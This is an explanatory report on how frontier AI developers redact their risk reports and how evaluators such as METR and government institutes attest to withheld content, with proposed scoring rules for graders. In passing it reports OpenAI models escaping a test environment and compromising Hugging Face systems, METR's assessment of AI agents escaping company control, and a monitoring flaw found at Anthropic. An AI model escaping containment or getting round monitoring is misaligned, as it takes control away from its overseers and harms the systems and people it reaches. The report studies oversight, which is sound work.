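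Anthropic also decides whether a report meets the definition. Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that it does, so the chief executive can't block that finding alone. The trust helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. At least 200 employees receive the full report and can object if they think the public version hides too much. These are real checks, but everyone involved works for the company or has a formal role in running it.

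The Trust can also request a review of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions apply. Anthropic added that power in April 2026, and thezvi noted that the Trust hadn't used it by the time of the August report.

Once a compulsory review begins, the terms are fairly strong. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic may withhold text from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not just because the text is sensitive. The reviewers assess the redactions with the same four tests METR used in 2025, including the narrow wording on materiality.

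### A caveat that readers didn't see

The August 2026 risk report shows that a few missing words can matter a lot. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace of AI progress is also part of the threshold for classifying a model as highly capable.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

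The public sentence would have passed every check a grader can make from the outside. It reads as a complete claim and was probably true. The missing caveat was still plainly material. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had much less reason to suspect that.

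The omission also affects the review procedure. Anthropic judges whether a model crosses the threshold, and so whether the first condition for a compulsory review applies. If the public version leaves out the company's doubts about that judgement, outsiders can't easily argue that a review is due. In this case, outsiders found out because Anthropic had given METR access anyway.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. As Cotra noted, Anthropic had said in an early November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That wording leaves room to argue about whether any model Anthropic already uses is "highly capable". The next risk report should show how Anthropic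 interprets its own rule.

### What other developers promise

Other developers have made weaker promises about redactions. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might redact or summarise its test results and safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety. It didn't promise to mark each redaction or to have an outsider assess them. xAI's August 2025 framework let the company redact for public safety, national security and intellectual property. xAI also said that it might give unredacted versions to qualified outside testers or government agencies, but it didn't commit to doing so, so a grader has no promise to check.

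Google DeepMind and Meta didn't set out a procedure for marking or reviewing redactions in their 2025 frameworks. But Google and Meta, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted outside scrutiny in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies could escape the companies' control. METR stated in the report that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

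That sentence is useful to a grader because it applies to every participant (xAI wasn't one) and would be false if METR had quietly dropped an important finding. But it covers only METR's report, not redactions in the companies' own publications. Anthropic is the only one of the five whose own redactions a grader can compare with a detailed written rule and a series of published outside reviews.

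### Making companies defend each redaction

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the EU, sets a much stricter example. Since October 2016, under a rule called Policy 0070, it has published the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply for approval. These reports describe how a company ran its trials and what it found.

A company can ask the agency to black out commercially confidential information, but it must explain separately for each passage how publishing it would harm the company's legitimate economic interests. A general statement that competitors would benefit isn't enough. Agency staff check whether the information is already public and whether the explanation is specific enough, then accept the proposal, reject it or ask for more detail.

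Most claims fail under these conditions. In its report on the first year, which covered 50 medicines, the agency said it had accepted about a quarter of the commercial redactions companies proposed. Only about 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages it published contained a commercial redaction. These figures exclude redactions of patients' personal data, which the agency handles separately.

We can't infer from the drug companies' record that three quarters of AI developers' redactions are unjustified. Drug companies knew that the agency would review their proposals, so they may have asked for more than they expected to get. Anthropic kept the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report to five, and METR found them all defensible, except for some information in one passage. Some AI secrets are also more sensitive than anything in a clinical report because they could help someone build a weapon, which trial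 results usually can't.

The figures do show that a company's belief that something is confidential is weak evidence that it is. Large companies with legal departments made these claims, and most of the claims didn't hold up when the companies were asked for specifics. An AI developer that doesn't have to justify its redactions to anyone has less reason to be careful than those companies did.

The agency also has powers that METR lacks. It holds the full reports because companies need its approval to sell their drugs, and it decides what to publish. METR can say that a redaction is unreasonable, but Anthropic can leave it in place. A closer equivalent for AI would be a regulator that receives the unredacted report and decides whether to allow each redaction.

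Such a system takes a lot of work. The agency suspended most publication under the policy in late 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and didn't restart it more broadly until 2023. But risk reports are far shorter than clinical reports, and a few specialists could review five redactions in one.

Graders can use part of the method without legal powers. They could ask developers to publish a table with one row per redaction, giving the type of information, its length, the specific harm that publication would cause and the conclusion that the hidden text supports. For the missing compute estimate in the pilot report, a row might read: "One figure. Increase in effective compute from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. Would help competitors estimate our training efficiency. Supports our claim that Opus 4 isn't dramatically more capable." This row reveals only what Anthropic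 eventually disclosed, and readers would have known from the start that the figure mattered.

A developer that can't fill in the column on harm probably shouldn't have made the redaction. One that enters the same phrase every time, such as "commercially sensitive", should earn less credit than one that explains each redaction.

### When the developer chooses the reviewer

METR did all of its reviews at Anthropic's invitation. A sceptic could fairly say that a company will choose a friendly reviewer and drop one that causes trouble. METR also depends on developers for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them even if they don't pay it.

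Anthropic's policy addresses some concerns about reviewers' independence. Reviewers must have incentives to be candid, which excludes teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The Trust has to approve the choice, but Anthropic draws up the options, and so few organisations are qualified that the Trust may not have many alternatives.

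METR's record is better evidence than the rules. It told readers that the February evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response, and that the August models might have crossed a threshold, although Anthropic had publicly suggested otherwise. A reviewer that wanted only to please its host would have left out these criticisms. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk assessment every time. That could be because Anthropic was right, but outsiders can't confirm this.

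Control over publication is a bigger problem than the choice of reviewer. Anthropic could have entirely vetoed publication of the 2026 reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and the February section, and readers might then have seen only the favourable reviews. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing these reports, so a missing review would have been conspicuous. Graders should look for such advance announcements and treat it as a bad sign if an announced review never appears.

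Developers can also redact their evaluators' reports. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also held a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions.

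Reviews by the same organisation can also differ greatly in depth. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of the August report and called the review relatively lightweight. A METR team reviewing the automated research section of the same report had extensive access to other unpublished data. A grader who recorded only "reviewed by METR" would give both reviews the same credit. The reviewers disclosed the difference, so graders should account for it.

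Even if a reviewer is perfectly independent, other experts can't find mistakes in the reviewer's opinion without seeing the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so a reviewer who approves a hidden safety argument is mostly giving an expert opinion, whereas an accountant checks a company's books against rules that other accountants know.

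This is a strong reason not to treat a review as a full substitute for publication, particularly when the hidden text supports a main conclusion. It's a weaker objection to redacting a contractor's name or a method of bypassing safeguards, because other researchers lose little and the reviewer only has to confirm what the text is about.

When scoring completeness, a grader could give full credit for a material redaction if the developer publishes a summary and a reviewer confirms having read the hidden text, explains what it contributed to the conclusion and discloses any power the developer had over the review. A reviewer's general statement that the redactions were "reasonable" should earn less. In the invented virology test, a more useful statement would be "We read the two redacted sentences. They describe a weakness in the test that would make the model's true score lower, and we agree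 that the weakness exists." Readers would then know which way the hidden evidence points, and another laboratory could look for the same weakness.

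## What if the developer can redact the outside evaluator's report?

Readers rely on an attestation because they can't see the content behind it. A developer that can also edit the attestation can remove the part readers most need. In the invented virology test, a reviewer might write: "We read the two redacted sentences. They describe a weakness in the test that would make the model's true score higher. The developer did not correct for it." A developer with a broad right to redact could cut everything after the first sentence as confidential. Readers would learn only that a reviewer had read the hidden text, which sounds like approval.

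A grader therefore needs to know what the evaluator agreed to before starting work, or at least what the evaluator has published about that agreement.

### The terms that matter

An evaluator has editorial control if it decides what its report concludes and the developer can only correct facts or ask for cuts. METR lacked this control under some earlier agreements, which required it to submit reports to companies for review and approval. For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the four participating companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval. It made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

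The permitted grounds for redaction matter almost as much. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper led by GovAI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed four: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other parties' confidential information. His proposal would not let a developer remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Some agreements have let the developer cut any nonpublic information. Under that rule, a developer can remove an embarrassing failure rate without giving a reason, as long as the rate has not been published. A list of grounds at least lets the evaluator dispute a redaction that fits none of them, although "commercially sensitive" could cover most of what an AI company knows about its own research.

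The most valuable right for readers is probably the evaluator's right to say that a redaction was material. An evaluator can write "The developer removed evidence that our second conclusion depends on" without revealing anything a competitor could use, and readers will then know not to treat the published evidence as the whole case. If the evaluator doesn't have this right, readers can't infer anything from the lack of a warning.

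A good statement about redactions can be short. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato explained in an online comment that METR had redacted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. Readers therefore know that longer extracts exist, and Sato added that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions.

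Some agreements let the developer block publication altogether. How much this harms readers depends on whether they know it happened. Suppose an evaluator invites ten developers to take part and would find a serious problem at four of them. If three of those four secretly withdraw, the public report covers seven developers, one of which has a serious problem. Readers would put the rate at about 14% when it is 40%. If the evaluator could announce the three withdrawals, readers would have good reason to be suspicious of those companies.

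A veto undermines a published favourable report less, since an honest evaluator would have reached the same view without the veto. But the evaluator may soften its criticism to avoid a veto.

Being able to delay a report is a milder form of the power to redact it. Reviews can take months even when nobody stalls. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on July 15 and appeared on November 5. A developer that could add a few more months might have replaced the models before anyone read the criticism. Agreements should therefore set a deadline for the developer's comments.

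Payment is the most familiar threat to independence. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and any payment that depends on the result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use. METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens too, and that it also uses these for research and engineering.

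Free tokens are worth money, so an evaluator should disclose them. They seem unlikely to have swayed METR's opinion, because METR raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months of 2026. A grader would still want to know whether any large donor had a stake in a developer.

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with developers affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but the high bar is more worrying because METR may have accepted some poorly justified redactions. Readers couldn't learn of any of these choices from redaction marks, and know about them only because METR disclosed them.

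### Three reports from 2026

The Frontier Risk Report, the investigation at OpenAI and the assessment of Anthropic's research all gave developers broad rights to redact, but they differ in how much readers can learn about the redactions.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation at OpenAI | Assessment of Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | METR | METR and Redwood Research | METR |
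| What the developer could remove | Any nonpublic information about itself | Any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work | Any nonpublic information |
| What the evaluator could publish regardless | A report on the industry, without the companies' approval | The scope and terms of the engagement | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
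| What readers learn about redactions | A general statement, with exceptions noted | How significant the redactions were | A general statement, a table of affected evidence and notes in the text |

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which nonpublic information METR could publish. METR pointed out a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't mark these removals.

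The general statement about redactions is good evidence that nothing else METR saw would have changed its view of the risk. But it doesn't help answer other questions, such as which company watches its AI agents most closely, because METR also let companies anonymise information about themselves.

The companies could also leave silently at any point before they approved nonpublic information for the report. METR disclosed this option, so readers have a reason to ask whether a fifth company started the process and left, but they can't tell whether one did.

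The investigation at OpenAI followed the escape of the company's models from a test environment and their compromise of systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices but worked there for six, in July and August 2026. OpenAI agreed to the further visits so that the two groups could clarify questions and address weaknesses in earlier drafts.

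OpenAI could redact nearly everything it hadn't already made public, except the agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. This exception is a useful minimum because readers can better judge a report with few details when they know what the evaluators were allowed to do. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the evaluators described their methods, their evidence and the significance of the redactions. They also disclosed that they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Those limits probably weakened the findings more than some redactions would have, so a grader should check an evaluator's access before counting the developer's redactions.

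METR had much better access when it assessed Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, benchmark scores, headcount and AI use. The redactions were also much heavier. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

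That reason is partly about competition, and partly about safety if faster AI progress is itself dangerous. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the redactions either way. In its redaction summary, METR attributes the reason to Anthropic and doesn't endorse it.

The published figures show how much readers lost. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

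A careful reader with only these numbers could defend 1.4 about as well as 1.9. METR may have chosen a figure near two because of what it saw in private, in which case the redacted information matters to the headline figure. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR calls that judgement substantially uncertain, and outsiders have even less evidence to check it against.

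METR's finding that no bottleneck it saw would stop progress from accelerating further, as listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has even less published support. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That's plausible, but the hidden evidence might not settle the matter, because METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

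METR handled these redactions about as well as its terms allowed. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it states that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. A grader can use the table to score each conclusion separately. The estimate of the pace deserves more credit than the finding on bottlenecks because readers can examine at least some of the evidence for the estimate.

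The report also gives some reassurance about editorial control. Anthropic didn't redact METR's main estimate, even though that estimate is somewhat at odds with the company's August statement that the speed-up was below a factor of two.

### The standing arrangements

Each of these engagements had a limited purpose. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced longer-term arrangements for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company with access similar to its employees'.

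Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) that METR's researchers would use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), says the arrangement covers six METR staff and compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so a grader shouldn't assume every outside review of Anthropic has the same protection.

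OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

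| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer veto a report? | No | The assessors publish independently |
| What can it redact? | Narrow categories | Confidential information |
| Can it delay publication? | The announcement's main terms include no such right | It can request a delay |

Both arrangements are better than a silent exit. Anthropic's limit on redactions looks stricter, because most of what happens inside a company is confidential in the ordinary sense. How strict either limit is depends on how the contracts define its terms. OpenAI's right to *request* a delay should do little harm if the evaluator can refuse, but could do a lot if refusing could cause the evaluator to lose access.

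The narrow grounds for redaction that Amodei proposed would probably still have allowed many of the cuts to METR's November report, because information that could speed up a competitor is commercially sensitive. METR's work for that report continued for two weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, yet METR describes Anthropic as having a right to redact any nonpublic information. A grader should go by the terms in each report, even when the developer has announced better ones.

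### How much credit each level of disclosure deserves

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* distinguishes four levels at which an evaluator could report to the public. At the lowest, nobody outside learns that a review took place. At the next, the evaluator publishes only the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates. A summary report adds the scope, the evaluator's access, the main findings, their limits and any recommendations. A detailed report also includes the methods, the evidence and the reasoning.

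The GovAI paper doesn't assign points to these levels. A grader scoring an item that the developer has withheld from its own report could use a scale like this, where 1 is full credit:

| Level | What the evaluator might publish about the virology test | Credit for the withheld item |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | 0 |
| Statement that a review occurred | "We reviewed the developer's biology tests in May." | 0, though it can confirm that an outside review took place |
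| Summary report | "We read the 50 questions and the prompts. The testing was adequate, with one weakness." | Usually 0.5 |
| Detailed report | "The prompts included web search and ten attempts per question. We reran 20 questions and got similar scores." | Up to 1 |

A bare statement gets no credit for the missing prompts because readers don't know whether the reviewer saw them. The paper warns that such a statement could create a false sense of security. A developer might quote it in a way that makes taking part in a review sound like passing one.

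The grader should choose the level separately for each withheld item. METR's November assessment is detailed overall, but where METR could only name the hidden evidence, readers learned no more than they would have from a summary. A short report can deserve full credit for an item if the evaluator explains exactly what the hidden content contributed to the conclusion. STREAM likewise allows full marks for a relevant attestation of any length.

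An attestation should also meet some conditions before it earns any of this credit:

- The evaluator identifies the content it read and who gave it access.
- The evaluator wrote the conclusions, and the developer could only correct facts and redact on stated grounds.
- The evaluator was free to say whether redactions affected its conclusions, and it did say.
- The developer couldn't block the report, or readers would have found out if it had.
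- The evaluator discloses payment, free services and any other reason it has to please the developer.

The evaluator's freedom to discuss redactions matters most. If the evaluator couldn't say that the developer had removed something important, the withheld item should score 0, because the remaining text could mislead readers. A missing payment disclosure is less serious, since the evaluator can correct it later. If the developer could veto the report, the grader could halve the credit unless the evaluator had announced the review in advance.

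Under these conditions, the Frontier Risk Report would get credit for METR's conclusions about risk, but little credit for the smaller details that companies removed without marking the cuts. Companies wouldn't have to publish those details.

The GovAI researchers recommend going beyond a minimum for credit, with continuous assessments and a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether redactions were material. Developers would have a narrow right to redact and would respond publicly, explaining which recommendations they accept, when they will act on them and why they reject the rest. An evaluator with an unresolved concern could take it to the company's board or another oversight body.

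Quarterly reports would also make a missing report easier to interpret. If an evaluator normally publishes in March, June and September, readers will notice if nothing appears in December. With one-off reviews, the developer can choose when to be reviewed, and may pick a time when it expects a good result.

The researchers think clearer disclosure commitments and a guarantee that developers can't block findings matter more than longer reports. That seems right, because a long report can still omit the evidence behind its main conclusion.

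### Would strict terms drive developers away?

Developers mostly give evaluators this kind of access voluntarily, so an evaluator that insists on strict terms may get none. METR offered the silent exit in its Frontier Risk Report partly for this reason. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepts them if they were necessary to get it. He also suggests that Congress should want to see the full version.

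Developers have good reason to worry that an evaluator with an employee's access may come across secrets unrelated to the review, and that a court could order the disclosure of documents they have shared. Evaluators also have security problems. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

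A private review can also improve safety even if the public learns nothing from it. During a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found a flaw in the company's internal monitoring, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day. An evaluator that insisted on full publication rights before starting might never have found it. This is a reason to credit Anthropic for its safety practices, but it doesn't justify completeness points for evidence that readers never received.

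So far, developers haven't withdrawn over stricter terms. METR dropped the old approval requirement for the Frontier Risk Report, and four large companies still took part. Anthropic later offered deeper access under an arrangement that gave it no veto. OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly committed to employee-like access, and xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support for the idea.

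This record is encouraging but short. The four companies could still leave without announcing it, and the later commitments came after serious incidents had put the industry under pressure. Companies might be less generous when that pressure eases. The November assessment also suggests that deeper access can lead to heavier redaction, because the evaluator sees more confidential information that must be left out of the report.

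The argument about access supports a developer's refusal to let an evaluator publish its training methods, but it is a much weaker reason to stop the evaluator from saying that a redaction was material. The developer might still object because the statement would make it look bad, but a grader has no reason to protect it from that.

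## Should results shared only with a government institute earn credit?

An evaluator such as METR can usually tell the public something about what it read, but a government institute may not be free to, or may prefer not to. A developer can therefore write "We shared these results with the UK AI Security Institute" and expect nobody to confirm or deny it. The claim may still be true, and the institute's experts may have read the results in full.

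### What the institutes receive and publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release, in what ministers call voluntary collaboration with developers. It had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The British government says little about which models those are. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google's Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that AISI aims to publish results where possible.

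AISI does publish a fair amount. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. It later published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which The Decoder covered in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI releases other work only in summary. It has said, citing internal tests from 2025, that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were then six to ten months behind the best models.

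CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, has more formal agreements. It announced its first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, but the announcement doesn't cover which results CAISI may publish.

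On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. According to Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments, even with AI developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect. Gizmodo added that CAISI would probably keep testing internally. Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish where it could.

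The pause had at least one exception. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model, is dated July 8 but includes a market valuation from July 17. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that by November the center had stopped publishing its research and had a new name, no permanent leader, and staff who reported informally to the White House.

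Outsiders can't read the current US voluntary testing framework either. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House finalised it on August 3 without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. A developer may therefore not be at fault if it can't get a public statement from the US center.

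### Three meanings of "we worked with the institute"

Suppose the developer of the invented virology test withholds its prompts and writes, "We worked with the UK AI Security Institute on biology testing." That sentence could describe any of three exchanges.

| What happened | What it would tell someone | Could it make up for the missing prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gave the institute access to the model | The institute learns how the model does on the institute's own tests | No, because the institute may never have seen the developer's prompts |
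| The developer gave the institute its own results and methods | The institute learns how the developer got 68% | Yes, if the institute attests to what it read |
| The institute gave its findings to the developer | The developer learns about problems it may have missed | No, and the developer now has something else it could publish or withhold |

Access, methods and findings are all shared in practice. CAISI receives models with reduced safeguards, which is a form of access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given AISI unpublished material about its monitoring system, which is closer to sharing its own methods. As for findings, a minister said in February 2026 that AISI works with developers to improve their safeguards when it finds weaknesses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

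A grader should check the wording a developer uses to describe the institute's involvement. "Tested by" suggests that the institute had access to the model, "shared our results with" suggests that the developer gave it documents, and "incorporated feedback from" suggests that the developer received findings in return. "Worked with", "engaged" and "consulted" could mean any of these, and a developer that wants credit for withheld results can easily be more precise.

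A developer could truthfully write "AISI tested our model before release" whether AISI had a little access or a lot. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* separates access to the model, information about the model and time. Access to the model ranges from only sending questions and reading the answers to examining its internal workings and training it further. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while some evaluators of other models have had more than 20 working days.

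### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that this appeared to break two pledges. One was a 2023 promise at the White House to publish reports for major new models more powerful than the state of the art. The other was made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where, according to TIME, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes took part in testing.

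On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the model had no report because it was an "experimental" release, and that Google had already run safety tests. That label is hard to reconcile with the release, because the public was already using the model. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt frontier AI development, dates free public access to March 25, while TIME reports that Google extended the model to all its free users a few days before Doshi's remarks. PauseAI also says Google didn't answer Fortune's direct questions about the UK institute's role.

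Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with a brief section on safety tests. On April 28 it added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

In July an MP asked the British government whether Google had kept its Seoul pledge. The minister did not say whether it had (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025), but expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, mentioned AISI's continuing discussions with developers, and welcomed Google's recently published safety framework.

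That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments (also covered in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo safety checks "including by UK AISI" during development. But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March 25 release.

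Both statements can be true if Google was still developing the model after its experimental release. But most readers would assume that a check during development happened before the public got the model. The date changes the meaning of the claim, and Google gave the date only after months of questions.

The critics' case is weaker on the report's timing than on the institute's role. The letter asked Google to set a timeline for future reports, which suggests that the Seoul pledge didn't contain a firm deadline. Google's delay wasn't unusual either, since OpenAI had published its Deep Research report 22 days after release and xAI still had none for Grok 4. But the pledge did include explaining the role of government institutes, and the phrase "third-party external testers" doesn't explain it.

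For a completeness score, nothing Google disclosed about AISI should have earned credit for missing content. The April document didn't name the institute. Google named it in August, but in a statement to a journalist rather than in the report. That statement was about access to the model, so it couldn't make up for the missing sample question or human baseline. Access after release also came too late to inform the decision to release.

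### How strong is the evidence?

A grader can sort claims of private disclosure by how much outsiders can verify.

| Step | A real example | Credit for the withheld item |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed claim | Google's mention of "third-party external testers", April 2025 | 0 |
| Named recipient with a date | Google's statement that AISI got Gemini 2.5 Pro after March 25 | 0, but the grader records it |
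| Confirmation of receipt | CAISI's list of US models it ran with safeguards disabled, July 2026 | 0 |
| Attestation of content | METR's reviews of Anthropic's redacted passages | Up to 1 |
| The institute's own published findings | AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | Up to 1, for the items it covers |

A name and a date still come from the developer, so they aren't enough for credit, but they are useful because someone can contradict them. Once Google gave the date as "after March 25", readers could tell that AISI hadn't tested the model before release, which they couldn't have learned from the phrase "third-party external testers".

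In Britain, it is hard to confirm that the government institute received a company's results. When an MP asked what information the government held on AISI's assessment of xAI's Grok, the government repeated that it does not give a running commentary, according to Parallel Parliament. If xAI had claimed that AISI approved Grok before launch, the government would presumably have given the same answer whether the claim was true or false.

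CAISI confirms more in an appendix to its GLM-5.2 report. The center states that it ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled. These safeguards are protections outside the model itself, such as filters. The public versions had them switched on, so CAISI had access that ordinary customers didn't. This doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI gave CAISI any results of their own.

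Neither institute seems to have published an attestation about a developer's withheld test results, so the example in the table comes from METR. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came close when it vouched for the 2026 cryptography findings, but it didn't explain what it had seen. In the invented virology test, an institute could attest to the prompts without revealing anything dangerous.

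The best evidence is a finding the institute publishes itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. AISI had built the network with stronger security than its previous ones and hadn't planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

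AISI also published the limits of the test. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Readers can use these details to decide how much to discount the results, which they couldn't do if OpenAI had said only that it shared its cyber results with AISI.

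AISI considers the result supporting evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models, which gives that specific conclusion useful outside support. But AISI's report describes AISI's test, so it can't supply missing details of OpenAI's own cyber tests, let alone its biology tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's system card on September 3, about three months before AISI's report. A grader should score the September version on what it contained and credit AISI's findings only if OpenAI adds them to a later version. Otherwise a developer could earn points for work it never mentioned to its readers.

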